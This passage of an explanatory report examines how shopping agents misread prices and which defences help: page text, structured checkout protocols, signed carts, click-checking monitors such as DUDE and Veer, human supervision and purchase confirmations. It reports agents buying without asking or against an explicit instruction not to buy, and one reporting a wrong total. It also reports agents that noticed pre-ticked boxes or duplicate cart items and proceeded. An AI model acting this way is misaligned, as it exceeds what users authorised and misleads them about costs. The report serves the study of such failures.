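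Larger characters narrowed the gap only once they were 24 pixels tall, which took 2.6 times as many image tokens. Models that reason before answering had little or no gap, because they usually quoted the relevant words in their reasoning first. GPT-6.1 lost 3.6 points when working from images and Gemini 4 lost none, so page text probably helps the newest models less in this way, though it can still supply a mark that the image has lost.

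### Where page text fails

The text and the screen can disagree. These examples are invented, but each uses a common way of building pages.

| On the screen | In the page text | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "$80" inside a promotional picture | The picture's description, if the shop wrote one | The page gives no price |
| A ticked box beside "Protection plan" | A ticked checkbox with no name | Something is selected, but it isn't clear what |
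| "-$13", with the minus sign drawn as an icon | "$13" | The plan costs $13 |
| "$13" followed by a small raised "99" | "13" and "99", with no decimal point | The price is $1,399 |

In the third example, page text replaces a recognition error with a coverage error. The text omits the sign, so the model could not find it by reading more carefully.

*Mind the Web* (2025) also warns that agents that read only a page's code may miss the content of images and advertisements. Missing labels are common too. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many commercial sites don't fully meet accessibility standards, mainly because their developers didn't do the extra work, and concludes that agents should combine the accessibility tree with screenshots. Shen and colleagues made screenshots the standard input for *OS-Omni* partly because they couldn't assume every application would supply clean structured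 information.

How the software fetches the text also matters. At a subscription merchant examined by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, a simple program that downloaded the pages received an empty shell, while a full browser could read every public page. But 105 of 555 merchants' sites gave neither program a readable home page when it identified itself as automated.

### Tests of mixed input

No published comparison seems to report how accurately agents read prices with and without page text. The available tests report task success instead, with mixed results.

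In *ProjGuard* (2026), a study of safety monitoring, GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of tasks from screenshots, with or without the accessibility tree added, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 61.5% to 68.0% with the tree. Adding screenshots to the tree has worked less well. On a set of calendar tasks in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) turned screenshots off for its shopping agent because adding them had lowered the agent's performance in an earlier benchmark.

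Task success is a poor measure of how well an agent reads a page. Success can rise without better reading, because the tree identifies exactly which element to operate and fewer clicks miss. That may account for much of GPT-5 mini's large improvement with the tree in *ComponentBench*. Success can also stay flat while reading improves, if agents mostly fail for other reasons. In the WebDecept tests, for example, having the prices as text didn't help GPT-5.1 catch totals inflated by 20%.

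A direct comparison would measure how often the same model misreads prices, including their signs, on the same pages when given a screenshot, the tree, or both.

### Prices sent as data

A shop can also send the order straight to the agent's software in a fixed format, so that nothing has to be read from a page. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and the separate Universal Commerce Protocol both standardise how agents and businesses carry out a checkout. The agent's software tells the shop which items it wants and where to send them, and the shop's computer replies with the order. A simplified version of the desk lamp order might look like this:

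| Field | Amount |
|---|---|
| Item: desk lamp | 8000 |
| Item: protection plan | 1000 |
| Delivery | 500 |
| Fee: handling | 500 |
| Total | 10000 |

A structured order lists the handling fee, which on a page could sit below the edge of the window, and it lists the plan even if no one noticed its box. It also removes the ambiguity in the Comcast offer, because an order has to state what the customer will pay rather than how much less that is than another plan. Structured prices can therefore prevent recognition errors, many interpretation and state errors, and some coverage errors.

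Structured prices introduce a small risk of error because payment software often gives amounts in cents, as here. A model that read 8000 as dollars would be wrong by a factor of 100. Ordinary code can convert the amounts to dollars before the model receives them.

Structured data can still be incomplete. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give the example of a return policy that says "exceptions apply". A program can find that field immediately and still be unable to determine whether the buyer can return the item. Similarly, a shop that needs an address to calculate tax can't include the final tax in its data until it has one.

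The data can also be wrong. Of the four large merchants the researchers examined closely, two labelled their data with categories that don't exist in the shared vocabulary, and one published unfilled template text as a product's name. These errors were in descriptive data on web pages, which shops may maintain less carefully than the system that charges the card.

Accurate checkout data also doesn't correct an earlier choice. If an agent rejected a cheaper lamp because it misread a search page, the shop will send accurate data about the more expensive lamp the agent chose instead.

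### What a signed cart proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds evidence of what each party agreed to. It uses two kinds of signed record, an Intent Mandate for what the user authorised and a Cart Mandate for the particular purchase. Each signature is a code computed with a secret key, and it lets others confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The protocol also requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers.

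If the shop signs the $100 order for the lamp, it can't later charge $110 or claim that it offered different terms without contradicting its own record. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues write that such a signature establishes that the merchant committed to the terms, but not that the terms are true. It also doesn't show that the cart matches the request, since the signature on the $100 cart is valid even though the user wanted no extras and a total of $95 or less.

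A program could catch this mismatch if the user's record stored the $95 limit and the ban on extras as data. But someone has to turn the user's sentence into those fields. If the agent does it and writes $950, every signature will still be valid, but the program will enforce the wrong limit.

In an example from Luitel (2026), *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

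Luitel proposes keeping the original request, turning it into limits that the user sees and approves, and attaching a reference to those limits to every later step. The retailer would check the limits before accepting the order. By his account, Google's protocol meets some of these requirements. The protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

### Adoption and evidence

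These protocols work only where merchants have adopted them, and evidence of adoption is limited. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues saw no merchant-signed offer at any of the four merchants they studied, but they stopped before checkout, where one might have appeared. They also note that OpenAI scaled back purchases inside ChatGPT in March 2026 and returned buyers to merchants' own checkouts. The Agent Payments Protocol's specification was still at version 0.2 in September 2026. In Reuters' shopping test that November, Muse still couldn't buy from several retailers.

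No published test seems to show how any of the three checkout and payment protocols affects price errors. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* comes closest, comparing agents that use ordinary shop pages, a search index or either of two kinds of direct connection to the shop. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite it as evidence that the way a shop presents itself changes how well agents do. But it didn't test the three protocols, so the case that they reduce price errors rests on how they work rather than on measured results.

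## Do outside checks and human approval catch misreadings?

Better inputs prevent some misreadings, and a second model or a person might catch some of the rest before the agent acts on them. Whether the checker succeeds depends largely on what it can see that the agent missed.

### Shared mistakes

The value of a check depends on how often the checker misses the errors that the agent actually makes:

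errors that get through = agent's error rate × share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose an agent misreads 2% of prices. If the checker misses 10% of those misreadings, 0.2% of prices still get through wrong. If it misses 90%, 1.8% get through wrong, which is barely better than having no checker. A model that reads 98% of prices correctly is therefore a poor checker if it misreads the same 2% as the agent.

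Comcast's "-$13" offer shows how this could happen. If shrinking the screenshot erased the minus sign, a second model given the same screenshot will also read "$13". A model given only the agent's report has even less evidence. Either checker could object that $13 is implausibly low, as Fowler did, but it could find the missing sign only with evidence that the shrinking didn't affect, such as the page text or a full-size crop.

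A checker can also be given a different task from the agent's. An agent trying to finish a purchase may overlook a ticked box, but a checker may notice it if its only task is to work out what the next click will commit the user to. No published study seems to measure how often checkers repeat agents' misreadings of prices. The closest evidence comes from two defences against dark patterns.

### Reviewing each click

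*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes DUDE, a vision-language model that checks an agent's clicks one at a time. DUDE receives the current screenshot, the user's task and the position of the proposed click. It classes the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only clicks classed as legitimate go through, and the agent has to try something else if a click is blocked.

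The researchers trained DUDE in two stages. The first used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. With c as the model's confidence, the reward for each judgement was:

- c if the judgement was right;
- −a × w × c if it was wrong.

A confident mistake therefore drew a larger penalty than a hesitant one. The weight w was 1 for rejecting a legitimate click, between 1 and 2 for misjudging an ineffective one, and 10 for approving a deceptive one. The factor a adjusted the penalty for ambiguous clicks. The penalty for approving deceptive clicks mattered most. When the researchers removed the weights, the rate of these approvals rose from 9.75% to 27.5%.

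In the second stage, another model examined the cases DUDE had got wrong and wrote guidance for it. The researchers tested each draft on some of those cases and on some that DUDE had got right, then had the model revise it. The guidance adds only 200 to 400 tokens to DUDE's prompt.

The table shows results on 200 tasks from news, booking, shopping and software sites, with a checker built on the UI-TARS model.

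| Agent | Tasks completed, without → with DUDE | Tasks in which the agent was deceived, without → with DUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% → 63.5% | 2.0% → 0.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% → 58.0% | 23.5% → 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% → 60.5% | 4.0% → 1.5% |

The UI-TARS row is the most informative, because the other two agents failed nearly everything without help and rarely fell for a trap. There, the agent and the checker came from the same model and looked at the same page. A model can evidently catch many of the errors another copy of itself makes if it has suitable training or guidance and a narrower question to answer.

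Much of DUDE's benefit comes from rejecting clicks that hit nothing useful, which has little to do with deception. Without DUDE, such clicks caused about 86.5% of GLM's runs to fail. Rejecting them gave the agent another try.

With the Qwen agent and a smaller checker, either stage alone increased the number of deceived runs, from 4 in 200 to 11 with the first stage and 9 with the second. Using both reduced it to zero. The agent also completed more tasks with either stage alone, so it may have met more traps because it got further. That can't explain the drop to zero, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to each stage correcting the other's weaknesses.

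The paper leaves parts of the test unclear. It gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages above 25 steps for some agents. It also says the main results used only the written guidance, although one of those results matches the figure it gives for both stages together.

DUDE has a more basic limitation for shoppers, because its training labels depend on where a click lands. On the desk lamp's checkout page, "Place order" is the right button whether or not the protection plan is ticked. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tried DUDE's second stage in WebDecept, the mock shop that can add a donation to the cart. The agent accepted the donation in 37 of 45 runs with that stage and in the same number without it. The researchers didn't test the trained checker, and they were comparing DUDE with their own defence.

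### Correcting the page before the click

That defence, Veer, is based on the idea that a correct click can have a bad result because of what is already selected on the page. Before each action, Veer predicts what the action will commit the user to and compares that with the user's request. The table shows this procedure for the desk lamp.

| Step | Desk lamp example |
|---|---|
| Record what the user authorised, quoting the request | A desk lamp, standard delivery, no extras, $95 or less |
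| Predict the result of the proposed click | An order that includes a $10 protection plan |
| Define the correction and what it must preserve | Clear the plan's box, but keep the lamp and standard delivery |
| Plan every step before changing the page | Click the box, which should then be empty |
| Carry out each step and check the result | The box is empty, so the agent can continue |

Nothing on the website can add to the user's authorisation. Veer also counts leaving a preselected option in place as a commitment, so it can flag an unwanted extra even if the agent never clicked it. If Veer can't determine whether an action is authorised, it looks for more evidence, and it blocks the action if the question remains unresolved.

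Some corrections take several steps, such as turning off two settings and then saving. Veer plans all the steps before clicking, because trying them out on the live page would change it. If a click doesn't have the expected effect, Veer drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one with the same aim. In one test, a user wanted a laptop's description and the agent was about to accept cookies. Veer's first click opened the cookie options as intended, but this didn't resolve the unwanted consent, so Veer planned another step. Checking the result of each click guards against the common state error of assuming that the click has achieved its purpose.

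Yang and colleagues tested Veer on WebDecept and on TrickyArena, whose mock sites contain dark patterns. A harmful outcome here means the deceptive design had its intended effect.

| Test | Harmful outcomes, without → with Veer | Tasks completed with no harmful outcome, without → with Veer |
|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one dark pattern (88 runs) | 29.5% → 4.5% | 60.2% → 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, two to four dark patterns (68 runs) | 54.4% → 14.7% | 38.2% → 67.6% |
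| WebDecept (315 runs) | 37.5% → 0.3% | 28.6% → 41.0% |

In the first row, harmful outcomes fell from 26 runs to 4. Three of those four runs involved a confusing design on the news site that every defence in the comparison failed against. A simple warning in the agent's prompt reduced the rate of harmful outcomes only to 17.0%.

Correcting the page was much more useful than blocking the click. A version of Veer that could only block still reduced harmful outcomes to 11.4%, but the agent completed just 51.1% of tasks, compared with 80.7% with no defence. With corrections, it completed 86.4%.

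The agent and Veer used the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, so they could make some of the same errors. But Veer also received the recorded state of each control, such as whether a box was ticked, and facts saved from earlier pages. Without the saved facts, safe completions fell from 85.2% to 77.3%. Veer could also take up to eight browser actions per task to gather evidence and make corrections.

None of this would necessarily have caught the Comcast error. If both the agent and Veer misread "-$13" as a price, Veer would predict that the user was about to get a $13 plan. Fowler had asked for a cheaper plan, so that result would look authorised.

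### What happened with inflated totals

Veer's 0.3% on WebDecept is one harmful outcome in 315 runs. Almost all the harm it prevented came from three of the seven traps.

| Trap | Harmful outcomes without a defence | Harmful outcomes with Veer |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated total (45 runs) | 39 | 0 |
| Redirected link (45 runs) | 39 | 1 |
| Added donation (45 runs) | 37 | 0 |
| Four pop-up and banner traps (180 runs) | 3 | 0 |
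| All seven (315 runs) | 118 | 1 |

The benchmark defines no safe way to finish a purchase with an inflated total or a redirected link, so an agent can avoid harm only by not completing the task. Veer's 129 completed tasks all involved the other five traps, so it completed none of the 90 runs with these two.

The zero for inflated totals therefore means Veer never let the false total through, but also that no user would have received the product. The score doesn't show how often Veer stopped because it had detected the false total, since a run that broke down earlier would count as equally safe. Completions with the other five traps rose from 113 to 129, so Veer wasn't just stopping at every checkout.

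These unfinished runs account for about two-thirds of the harm that Veer prevented on WebDecept. The other five traps better test whether Veer can protect a user and still complete the errand. On those traps, harmful outcomes fell from 17.8% to zero, and the agent completed 57.3% of tasks. Nearly all of that improvement came from removing the donation.

A simpler defence than Veer may be enough to stop an agent at an inflated total. *DECEPTICON* tested a guard model that examines the page and warns the agent, which reduced harmful outcomes on that trap from 39 to 1. A fixed warning in the prompt reduced them only to 35. A separate model inspecting the page apparently noticed a problem that the agent overlooked even with the fixed warning. The results don't show how often either defence would stop the agent at an unusual but legitimate charge, such as the lamp's $5 handling fee.

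### People watching an agent

Human supervisors have different weaknesses. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), later published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared people working alone with people supervising Operator.

In one study, six agents first worked unsupervised on 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Some agents noticed the problem and carried on. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted a pre-ticked box for sharing information and left it ticked. Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in a shopping cart and proceeded to checkout. In these cases the agents failed to act on what they had noticed, so reading the page more accurately wouldn't have prevented the errors.

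The researchers then recruited 22 people without telling them the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

People avoided more of the traps when supervising, doing better on ten of the 16 designs, equally well on four and worse on two. With a pre-ticked option, the share who avoided the trap rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. With forced registration, which makes an optional account look compulsory, it fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

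But much of this result may be due to Operator itself. In the unsupervised phase, it avoided 11 of the traps without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table groups the tasks by these two outcomes, using simple averages of the published rates.

| Tasks | Traps avoided by people alone | Traps avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 traps that Operator had avoided | 90% | 98% |
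| The five that Operator had asked about | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people watching the first 11 tasks usually only had to leave it alone. The other five depended on the viewers' judgement, and they fell for the trap nearly half the time. The study can't show how much supervision improved on Operator alone, because it had no comparison in which Operator continued without an answer.

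People often avoided a trap, even without identifying it, by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. But a shopper who abandons the task doesn't get the product.

Participants also paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live view and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

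Supervisors can therefore make the same coverage errors as the agent. If the agent never scrolls down to the handling fee, the fee never appears in the view the supervisor is watching. The supervisor might catch a misread digit on the visible part of the page, but only by reading the figure independently. Tang and colleagues didn't measure that.

*Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a university article by Tran about the study, reports that people fell for the designs more often when supervising an agent. The study's figures show that they fell for most designs less often, although they did notice less.

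### Asking before a purchase

Most people can't watch every click, so developers usually have the agent ask for approval before an important action. Tang and colleagues found that when the agent explicitly asked, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined its action and almost always approved it.

OpenAI's January 2025 system card lists such confirmations among Operator's safeguards. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 everyday prompts. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI reported that the safeguards reduced this rate by about 90%, which would leave roughly one error per 100 prompts. The safeguards also included refusing risky tasks and monitoring the agent, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of confirmations alone.

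Soon afterwards, Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and was making the requirements stricter. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model later in 2025, it gave the model extra training on when to ask and when to refuse. The new version asked for confirmation in 100% of the financial transactions in OpenAI's own test set, which is a clear improvement but doesn't show whether the agent quoted the right amounts.

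OpenAI made a similar promise when it replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* reports that OpenAI said the agent would ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, including purchases. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page for the agent still listed confirmations for "high-impact actions", along with a watch mode that requires supervision on certain sites. According to an index of AI agents hosted at MIT, ChatGPT agent needs the user's input to check out, but in some cases it can carry on if the user doesn't answer a request for feedback.

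Other agents have been less consistent about asking for approval. In *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio had Perplexity's Comet browser shop for an Apple Watch on a fake Walmart site. In one run, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting such failures, but the variation between runs is still a reason not to assume that an agent will always ask.

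### What the user approves

Operator reported a total of $19.68 only after it had bought the eggs. If it had asked Fowler to approve that amount first, OpenAI's test would have counted the confirmation as a success, even though the shop was about to charge $31.43. Whether Fowler caught the error would have depended on what the confirmation showed him.

| What the user approves | Likely result with the eggs |
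|---|---|
| The agent's statement that the total is $19.68 | The user approves, and the shop charges $31.43 |
| A picture of the checkout screen | The user can spot the fees only if they are visible, which Fowler doubted |
| The shop's own itemised total | The user sees $31.43 and can decline |
| A limit of $19.68, enforced by the payment software | The purchase fails |

The shop's itemised total gives the user evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent read the page. Tang and colleagues recommend also showing what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. Their participants wanted to know, for example, whether it had looked for hidden fees. The researchers also warn against giving people too much to read at once.

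Unlike the others, the rule in the last row works even if nobody notices the mistake. Google describes such a rule for a US service that buys a product after the user confirms a total. The service is designed to complete the purchase only if the final price is no higher than that total. If an agent had quoted too low a figure, such a rule would make the order fail rather than let the user be overcharged.

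A limit on one payment doesn't control later ones. The first bill for the invented internet plan A would pass a $43 limit, but the bill would rise to $73 in the seventh month. To prevent that, the user would have to see the later price before approving the first bill, or the payment software would have to apply the $43 limit to every bill.
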